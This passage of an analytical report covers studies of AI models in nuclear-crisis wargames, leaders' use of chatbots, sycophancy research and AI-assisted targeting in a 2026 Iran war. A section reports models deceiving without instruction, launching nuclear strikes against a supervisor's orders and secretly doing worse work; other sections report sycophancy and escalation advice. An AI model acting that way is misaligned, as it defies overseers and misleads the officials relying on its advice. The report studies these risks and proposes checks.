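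When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. This is a demanding test, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time. More worryingly, for 24% of the prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A prime minister who asked such a question once would not know that asking again might produce a very different recommendation.

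Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model. But it also recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model might also be repeating a country's reputation, and the benchmark cannot distinguish this from knowledge of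 the country's policy.

In the 2025 benchmark, models recommended force more readily when advising the United States than when advising China or Russia, but in 2026 the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations. Both results may be right, because the models and the kind of force differed. Together they make it hard to describe the models as simply for or against one side.

Dramatic wording had a smaller effect than the choice of country. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and a large nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear recommendations by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

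The list of options distorted some results here too. Models often refused to cooperate on arms control when the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers repeated a few of those questions with "none of the above" as a third choice, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 suggested cooperating on certain conditions, which is a normal opening position in diplomacy.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions. But the company builds planning systems for the US military, including one that Drinkall describes as drafting courses of action, so it has an interest in how people read such results. The team has published its scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the work.

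### The same question in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 3.1, in four languages. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. The table shows how often two of the models recommended launching, out of 30 attempts at each question.

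| Alpha's position | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English | Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will lose unless it launches | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level with its opponent | 93% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Will win without launching | 40% | 0% | 53% | 13% |

Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt for the last situation and told it which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of attempts when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese, so the language of the reasoning mattered even when the question stayed the same. But the seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English also raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, about as large an effect as switching languages.

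Claude used more moral language in Japanese, such as a reference to the "moral cost" of a launch. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings influenced the models, although none of them mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The English answers fit part of this explanation, because when Alpha was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet launched less often in answers with moral language (1 of 13) than in those without it (11 of 17).

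Asking in Japanese does not reliably prevent launches. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most attempts in every language. French reduced Claude Sonnet's unnecessary launches to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53% to 100%. British and Japanese officials could ask the same model the same question in their own languages and get opposite advice.

### Why the studies disagree

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare their designs.

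| Study | Task | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play a leader over many turns and win territory | Reached the level of a nuclear strike in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a launch is certain to win | Launched in 93% to 100% of attempts |
| Nuclear benchmark | Recommend one of five responses to a single situation | Recommended a nuclear strike in under 2% of answers |

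Part of the gap between Payne's tournament and the nuclear benchmark arises because Payne counted games while the benchmark counted individual answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices between them in each game. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one strike.

The rest probably comes from the situations. In a long game, each side reacts to the other's last move and the crisis gets worse, while each benchmark question starts afresh. Payne and Touchent also rewarded escalation with victory, and the benchmark had no winner. Governments need to know both what a model tends to suggest when it first hears about a crisis, which the benchmark shows, and what it may do after several rounds of pressure, which Payne's tournament shows.

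Nobody has established why the models escalate as much as they do. Payne suggests that they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that they learned from Cold War writing in which small nuclear weapons seem usable. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers, and they also treat the question as open.

### What a role-played leader shows about an adviser

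A model playing a president produces what such a character would do in a story with certain rules. Payne's briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so some of Gemini's wild behaviour may have been accurate role-play. The role does not fully explain it, because each model played both leaders and kept much of its own style. But advising a leader is a different job from playing one. An adviser can say that none of the options is good, ask for more information or suggest a telephone call, and someone else makes the decision. Payne's results are therefore weak evidence that a model would advise a real prime minister to launch nuclear weapons.

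The simulations are better evidence about two other uses. The first is playing the enemy. A prime minister's staff might ask a model to respond as a foreign government would if the navy boarded a ship flying that country's flag. Payne's models did something very close to this. His results suggest that such an opponent may be too ready to escalate and too reluctant to compromise. A government that rehearsed a crisis this way could conclude that its rival will never make a deal.

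The models in Payne's games predicted each other's moves fairly well until a deadline changed how their opponents behaved. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and read GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. Claude had learned its opponent's habits accurately, but GPT-5.2 behaved that way only when it had plenty of time.

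The deadline effect may also occur when models give ordinary advice. A prime minister with one hour to decide will naturally say so in the prompt. Her staff could ask the question with and without the time limit and treat any difference between the answers as a warning. The deadline affects which options are practical, but not whether the cargo is dangerous.

### What the tests leave out

Pozniak and Sania group the difficulties of testing foreign-policy advice under three headings, and the crisis simulations run into all of them.

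First, the simulations represent diplomacy as a choice from a fixed list of moves, which real diplomacy does not have. Payne offered the models 30 options, and the nuclear benchmark offered five. In the "none of the above" follow-up, the models rejected the listed responses in 19% of the escalation answers.

The second is inference, or working out what is true from unreliable information. Payne's models faced opponents who bluffed, but the models always learned afterwards what their opponents had done, whereas a prime minister may never find out who ordered a shipment.

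The third is specification, or defining success. Payne measured success by territory, Rivera's team scored escalation, and the nuclear benchmark does not mark any answer as right. Each choice is defensible, but a model could look excellent on one measure and dangerous on another.

The 12 relevant papers Pozniak and Sania found include the studies by Rivera's and Lamparth's teams, but not the 2025 CSIS benchmark or Payne's tournament. Adding the missing studies would make little difference overall. Most of this work tests models by themselves, on invented situations. By the end of 2026, developers had also released stronger models than any in the studies described here.

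There are few public tests, partly because governments do not want to reveal where they use AI and suppliers do not want to publish their failures. This secrecy also means outsiders cannot tell how many allied ministries depend on the same model and share its mistakes.

The bounded tasks that Pozniak and Sania propose are easier to score. Evaluators could measure how often a system that looks for signs of escalation raises a false alarm, and they could mark down a system that lists options if it omits a legal and peaceful one. Pozniak and Sania would also compare officials working alone, the model working alone and the two together. None of the crisis simulations made that comparison, though it matters most for a government that intends to keep people in charge.

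### Whether the model is trying

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model does its best and follows instructions. The models in Payne's tournament deceived one another, but the rules allowed bluffing, so this is weak evidence about whether they would deceive the people they work for. Tests by Xu and colleagues in 2025 are more relevant. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), some of the 12 models in those simulations used deception without being told to and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this behaviour.

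In November 2026 OpenAI reported that a model can do worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. If a model's list of options for the cargo ship left out a request to the flag state, the prime minister's staff could not tell from the list whether the model had overlooked the idea, judged it useless or made little effort.

One check is to give a model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. Staff could have it search 200 old manifests for suspicious cargo, telling it half the time that the search is for a safety inspection and half the time that it is for a military boarding. If it finds fewer of the known smugglers when told the search is for a boarding, something other than ability is affecting its work. The check needs cases with known answers, so it can cover the manifest search but not the decision to board.

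## Leaders and ministries that consult AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments mostly use AI for more routine work than the decisions in those simulations. Outside war, documented uses range from sorting letters to advising a cabinet, and a system's title is not a reliable indication of how much it does.

### Sorting and drafting

In 2025 a review of Britain's water industry received more than 50,000 responses. Officials used Consult, a tool the government had built, to sort them into themes. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The checking averaged about a second and a half per response, so the experts can have read only a small part of what people wrote. The government estimates that using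 Consult everywhere would save 75,000 days of work a year.

Consult supplies facts, which is the lowest step on the scale of delegation, and ministers still decide what to do about the water companies. But they may never hear of an objection that the tool misses. If 12 of the 50,000 people described the same rare problem and Consult filed their responses under a general heading, a checker who read 500 randomly chosen responses would have about an 11% chance of seeing any of the 12.

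Campaigners can also use AI to write responses to government consultations, so officials who summarise the responses with AI could be summarising text that AI wrote. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, warns that campaigners could flood consultations with plausible submissions. A British AI tool for objecting to planning applications already exists.

Some legislatures use AI to work on legislation. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found mistakes in legislation that let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to consider such tools. AI is well suited to finding loopholes because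 a lawyer can check each one by reading the clause.

### Ministers' own research

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, revealed in May 2026 that he had built himself a "second brain" with open-source software called NanoClaw. It collects transcripts, speeches and other material, much of it his own, in a searchable database. *Can AI broker peace?*, Karishma Vaswani's column in The Star, reports that he joked that he does not dare switch it off. He also said that "you can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability".

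Balakrishnan is well placed to check this tool because he will often notice if it misquotes him. The risk is that a memory built largely from his own words will repeat his opinions back to him. Vaswani worries instead that such tools could draft the briefs and speeches from which junior diplomats learn their trade.

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, used ChatGPT for general questions, some of which the magazine New Scientist obtained through a freedom of information request. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. The question about small businesses came closest to policy advice, but he asked for an explanation, not a decision.

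His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not use chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu, which reports the reply to a request made in April 2026. Both used AI in private life. But the government said it was using AI tools to support the work they directed.

In the United States, President Donald Trump told reporters in 2026 that he used AI, but when they asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* also reports that a congresswoman's staff accidentally left text from Claude in a summary of a defence bill amendment. Nobody outside the White House can judge Trump's questions the way the public could judge Kyle's, which a journalist obtained under Britain's information law.

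### Advisers and ministers in name

Four governments have attracted attention for giving AI an advisory role or an official title.

| Case | The announcement | The function | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ION, Romania, March 2023 | "Honorary adviser" to the prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă | Gathers opinions and complaints that Romanians post online | Ciucă left office in June 2023, and there is little sign that ION affected policy |
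| Chatbots, Sweden, August 2025 | The prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used them for a second opinion | Answer general questions | It was a personal habit, which creates no office for a successor to inherit |
| National AI System, United Arab Emirates, June 2025 | Advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 | Analyses proposals and gives technical advice, without a vote | The government has published little about the advice |
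| Diella, Albania, September 2025 | "Minister" for public procurement | Began as an assistant on the government's services website | It is unclear whether Diella has decided any tender |

Ciucă presented ION as a world first, according to the news site Telegraf. ION's function was closer to opinion polling than to giving advice, and people who complain online are not a representative sample of the public.

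Kristersson said he asked chatbots what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view is one of the better uses of a chatbot. His spokesman said he did not share sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a Swedish specialist in responsible AI, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Her objection would be strong if the chatbot had been making decisions. Kristersson's human advisers are also unelected, but people can find out who they are and whom else they work for.

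Diella was the only one of these systems announced as making the decisions itself. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said it would gradually take over awarding public contracts and make tenders completely free of corruption. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for Diella, so a person is still legally accountable for it. The government did not explain how people would oversee Diella's choices. In December 2025 prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that had developed Diella of rigging tenders. People still write the criteria the software applies and enter the bids it compares.

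### "I asked Gemini"

South Korea launched the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency on 2 October 2026, as part of a reform that took independent investigative powers away from prosecutors. On 20 October its first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae-myung. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from cabinet meetings because they might have to investigate the people there. Kim's attendance was especially sensitive for Lee, whose trials on corruption allegations had stopped when he became president. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026) describes what followed.

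On 21 October Lee answered his critics with a post on X headed "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI model. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reproduces the post in full. It calls the case for excluding the heads of the new agency and the prosecution service unconstitutional and sophistry. It then cites the constitution, which places executive power in a government headed by the president; a law that lets him supervise the heads of all central agencies; and rules that allow important agency heads to attend cabinet meetings and speak.

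Lee did not publish his question. He may have asked who is allowed to attend cabinet meetings, or why his critics were wrong. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that suited them.

| Politician | Question | Answer, as the politician reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Jae-myung | Not published | Excluding the chiefs contradicts the law |
| Na Kyung-won | Not reported | Using the president's supervisory power to justify attendance could threaten the agencies' neutrality |
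| Kim Jae-won | Isn't attendance likely to damage public trust in fair and independent investigations? | Attendance may be legal, but it invites doubts about independence and calls for caution |
| Jang Dong-hyeok | What should happen to Lee's trials? | They should resume, of course |

Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". An article by OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, points out that she was also careless with the answer she got from Gemini. Gemini had written that a president who put pressure on individual investigations might give grounds for impeachment. Na dropped the condition and called the attendance itself grounds for impeachment.

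Kim Jae-won played his exchange with Gemini at a party meeting. According to OhmyNews, Gemini's warning became stronger when he added that the president was himself a defendant. He then suggested that Gemini should be president instead, since it had no criminal record. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reports that Gemini expressed sympathy with his frustration but replied that AI could not govern or make responsible judgements.

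The answers conflicted less than the politicians suggested. In Kim's version, too, the law probably allowed the chiefs to attend. Experts interviewed by the news agency Newspim were divided in much the same way. Choi Hyun-sun, a professor of public administration at Myongji University, thought the president's supervisory power allowed the chiefs to attend. Cha Jin-a, a law professor at Korea University, agreed that the president could invite them, but said that they had no duty or automatic right to attend and that the old custom protected trust in their neutrality. Lee's post moved from whether the arrangement is legal to whether it is proper, which the constitution does not settle.

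Lee's office replied that he had used Gemini to check legal facts, not to ask how to govern. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, pointed out that Lee had made the same argument at a televised cabinet meeting on 13 October. According to another OhmyNews article, Lee himself wrote that he already knew the answer and had quoted Gemini to show how elementary his critics' mistake was.

The dates support this defence. Lee had stated his view eight days before the post, so he was not deferring to Gemini. But an official told the broadcaster SBS and other reporters that the post was not simply a copy of Gemini's answer, and that the word "unconstitutional" expressed Lee's own opinion. The post was headed "I asked Gemini", so readers could not tell which words were the machine's. Lee had therefore made a political opinion look like the finding of a neutral machine. When a reporter objected that keeping the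 chiefs out would not actually be unconstitutional, the official replied that the Korean wording only meant something like "unconstitutional in character", according to the news site Pressian.

The exchange seems to have changed nobody's mind. The Korea Times reported that Kim Ji-yong attended the cabinet again on 27 October, and he also attended on 3 November. Other leaders may conclude that it is safer to keep their use of chatbots secret, since Lee faced days of ridicule after telling the public something about how he used AI, while critics had nothing to quote from Trump because he refused to.

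### How the question shapes the answer

Framing or sycophancy could explain why Gemini seemed to agree with everybody. Questions framed around the president's legal powers and around public trust call for different answers, and both can be accurate. With sycophancy, the judgement itself shifts towards the user's opinion. Chance may also have contributed, as it did in the nuclear benchmark. To separate these explanations, someone would have had to ask Gemini the same neutral question many times, then add the user's opinion and see what changed. None of the politicians is known to have done so.

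Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it praised almost anything they said.

Park Soo-young, an opposition lawmaker, claimed that Gemini gives users the answer they want if they press it, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. *SycEval* (2025), by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, tested something similar by asking three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then challenging their answers. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. In about 44% of all cases they replaced a wrong answer with a right one, as a good adviser should, and in about 15% they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The models are now old, and a dispute about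 political neutrality may have no correct answer, unlike one about mathematics.

In *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more. If the same happens with disputes between countries, a foreign minister who consults a chatbot could become less willing to compromise and more trusting of its advice.

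Small changes in wording can reduce sycophancy. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Ask Don't Tell* (2026) that models were much more sycophantic when users stated an opinion than when they asked a question, especially when they sounded certain. Having the model turn the user's statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Kim Jae-won's "isn't it likely that" was phrased as a question but implied an opinion.

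A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might learn a leader's opinions and repeat them back, even when the question is neutral. Choi Eun-seok, a spokesman for the main opposition party, suggested that Lee had consulted "another Lee Jae-myung" and compared such a chatbot to a treacherous courtier. Choi had no evidence about Lee's account, but the concern is reasonable for any leader who uses one chatbot every day. Before he took office, Lee had said that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

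### When many governments use the same models

Lee and his opponents all consulted a product made by the same American company. Rulers have always had fallible advisers, but they have rarely shared one with so many other governments.

Suppose ten foreign ministries each interpret a difficult clause in a treaty, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. If their lawyers work independently, one ministry on average will be wrong, and there is almost no chance that all ten will be. If all ten instead accept the same answer from one model with the same error rate, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten will be wrong, leaving no ministry to point out the mistake.

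Governments that buy models from different companies may still get many of the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one large set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Yet the Korean dispute shows that users of the same model don't always get the same advice. Governments could have the same gaps in their knowledge and still each get the advice they wanted.

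Dependence on a foreign supplier is a separate problem. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics at the Hertie School, told Stokel-Walker that an outage, a sudden change to a model or pressure from the vendor could all affect decisions. This concern has a precedent in ordinary software. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to a European alternative.

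Questions put to a chatbot can also reveal secrets. If a prime minister's office asks a commercial chatbot about the law on boarding ships under a particular flag, the company gets a strong hint about what the navy is planning. Contracts can forbid the company to keep the question or train on it, but a government or court in the company's home country may still be able to demand records. A state that runs a model on its own computers avoids much of this risk, though this is only practical if the model is good enough.

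Many governments may also absorb the same political slant. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) reviews several attempts to measure it. David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 models in 2024, and most of them came out left of centre. In 2025 the testing company Promptfoo tried 2,500 political statements on leading models, and all of them came out left of centre. Another study found that a model's position shifted with the language of the question. However, a model's answers about taxes or abortion are weak evidence of how it would advise on a treaty. Slant is easier to predict on some foreign policy questions. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a ministry that asks a Chinese model about Taiwan can expect Beijing's view.

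### A test on Romanian laws

Lucau and Voicu tested models on real legislation instead of questionnaires. They took 15 proposals from Romania's parliament, each with an official memorandum explaining the reasons for it. They gave six models a description of each legal change, without the memorandum, and had them infer the official reasons. Each model answered five times per proposal, for a total of 450 answers. Another model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how close it came to the memorandum.

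| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of the arguments | Accuracy of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The three Llama models, which a government could run on its own computers, did clearly worse than the three it could use only through a company. All six are now well behind the best models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

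The models did best on laws that carried out European Union directives or made procedural changes, where the average score was 4.53. Such laws exist in many countries and follow familiar patterns. The models did worst, scoring 3.93, on a proposal that reserved money for a particular religious institution. They offered plausible general reasons for it but lacked the local political knowledge to explain why this institution was to get money at this time. Claude Haiku often found the right kinds of argument but supported them with invented article numbers, wrong dates or institutions that did not fit.

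The high scores overstate the models' ability. The judge never gave less than 3 and tended to prefer longer answers, which the three leading models wrote. A memorandum is also a politician's public case for a law, so a model that reproduces it has predicted the politician's arguments without showing that the law is a good idea. Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of local politics is a greater danger to legislators than a fixed political slant. Their results show that the models have this ignorance, but the study did not measure slant in the answers, so it cannot compare the two dangers.

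### What diplomats say

Mahvash Siddiqui, an American diplomat for more than 20 years, draws on experience to argue for AI in *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*. When Islamic State seized the Mosul Dam in Iraq in 2014, Siddiqui was the embassy's only science officer and had no army hydrologists to call on. Siddiqui had to brief the American commander every day on whether the dam might collapse, using physics and calculus learned long before. An AI system that turned the instrument readings into a plain assessment would have been welcome. Someone with rusty physics would have found that assessment hard to check, though engineers elsewhere could have tested the system in advance on other dams.

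Siddiqui also recalls that in 2013 local Iraqi and Syrian news reports described foreign fighters arriving in Iraq, while officials in Washington believed the country was stabilizing. Software that translated and combined those reports might have produced a clearer warning. But a better warning may not lead to action. In Siddiqui's third example, a State Department team used AI in early 2021 to measure an 800% surge in coordinated disinformation about Afghanistan, and resistance within the bureaucracy stopped the response the team proposed.

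Siddiqui argues against handing more of the work to AI because it cannot build trust or sense the mood of a room. Siddiqui's example is Britain before the Brexit referendum, where hundreds of conversations revealed anger about immigration that the London press rarely reported. Opinion polls at the time also showed that immigration was a leading public concern, which weakens the example. Siddiqui's argument about the risk of relying on private suppliers is more convincing. Diplomatic reports hold decades of a country's institutional memory, and a company that stores them might suffer a breach, change its plans or get a new owner.

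fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, by a member of the Foreign Service Journal's editorial board, is more sceptical. It cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a warning against asking diplomats whether a tool helps them and taking their word for it. The essay also overstates the 2025 CSIS benchmark by describing models in general as too ready to escalate.

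Its best argument is that people can check a machine's work well only if they could have done it themselves, and in a foreign ministry those people are the career specialists. A ministry that wants to save money may decide that their knowledge is the easiest thing to replace with AI. If it dismissed its Iraq specialists, it would lose the people who could tell whether an AI briefing on Iraq was any good.

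## AI in the Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began the war with Iran on 28 February 2026. By then, the US Department of Defense had cut the teams that work to protect civilians from American attacks by about 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). At Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, the team shrank from ten people to one. Meanwhile, Central Command was relying on AI to prepare strikes much faster than before.

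### From sensor data to a commander's approval

Central Command's main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The military calls the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain", and Maven now covers much of the middle of it. The list below combines the Los Angeles Times article with The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*, which relays reporting by The Guardian.

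1. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture. Potential targets can include sites that analysts listed as military years ago.
2. It identifies possible targets and ranks them.
3. It recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and of past results against similar targets. It can also assess the legal grounds for a strike.
4. Staff review the proposed targets. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and lawyers have traditionally taken part in the process.
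5. A commander approves or rejects each strike, and a crew launches the weapon.

Staff once needed hours to draw up a list of proposed targets and check how they fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

On the five-step scale of delegation, Maven goes as far as making a recommendation. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said a human always makes the final decision about what to strike and when. His statement does not cover how much the people who approved the strikes knew about each target at the time.

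The role of language models is less clear. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that Anthropic's Claude provided an extra "reasoning layer" within Maven. Such a model might summarise reports or answer questions about a target, but the Pentagon has not published what staff asked Claude or how they used its answers. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous targeting. Central Command kept using Claude because Maven depended on it, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*.

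American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. They had hit more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Harding counts 5,500 strikes after 11 days. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total at about 13,000 targets after one month, while Brennan gives that total after 38 days.

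Staff prepared many targets in advance and worked on them at the same time, so these figures do not mean that a commander had 86 seconds for each decision. Cooper described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq, which the United States carried out without any such software, so AI does not explain the whole pace.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, at about 10:45 on the first morning, roughly an hour after the bombing began. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

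Death counts vary. The table compares figures from ProPublica, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), the Los Angeles Times and O'Connor.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica, citing Iranian health officials | More than 165 | Most of the dead were under 12 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 11 March | At least 175 | Scores |
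| Chatham House, 27 March, citing Iran | At least 168 | Most of the dead |
| Los Angeles Times, 21 September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| O'Connor, 26 November | 156 | 120 |

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

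Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described its findings to reporters anonymously, blame a series of smaller failures. The administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Nobody from the civilian-protection teams reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why.

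Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. This may be correct under its contracts, but some users believed otherwise and took the lack of a warning as a sign that someone, or something, had checked the data. This is the omission form of automation bias, which the West Point experiment on cadets and aircraft did not test.

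People have made several different claims about AI's part in the strike, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI looked at the school and mistook it for a base | The officials' account points elsewhere, because the wrong label was already in the database |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | The officials say it emerged as a recommended target after staff entered it, but not how far the software determined its rank |
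| Staff relied on Maven to catch old data | The officials say some did |
| Maven's speed reduced the time for checking | The order for a fast, large attack came from people, though Maven made it easier to carry out |

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear, but also cited a preliminary assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list. Both reports are consistent with the investigation's later account, in which people left the wrong label in place for years and others trusted software to catch the error.

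The same kind of mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Officials had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence about Minab, but argues that AI systems amplify existing failures. That is plausible, since a faster process puts more outdated entries in front of a commander each day. Showing that it happened would require knowing how often such errors occurred in earlier wars, which is hard to establish.

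A shortage of time does not fully explain the mistake either. If ten minutes with a recent satellite image is enough to raise a doubt about a target, one person would need about four working weeks to check 1,000 targets, but Central Command's original team of ten could have done it in about two days. The school had also been there for years, so staff could have checked it long before anyone ordered an attack. Still, the team might not have caught the mistake, and the officials do not say that it would have.

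In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

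The Pentagon has not published its own findings on the school strike. In March, Democratic lawmakers asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had then verified it, according to Common Dreams. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports a further demand in July. The next day, Trump said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The officials involved said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Until the Pentagon releases the findings, outsiders cannot tell what Maven displayed about the site, whether anyone asked Claude about it, or whether the people who approved the strike saw a recent image.

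Palantir has since changed Maven so that it rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The Decoder describes another proposal, to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. That might be the better check, because a public map is a separate source, as the ground radar was for Petrov. Either change would give staff good reason to expect the software to catch errors, as some wrongly did in February. If they then stop checking for themselves, the software will have to catch the errors they used to find as well as those they missed.

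### A false report about a Chinese ship

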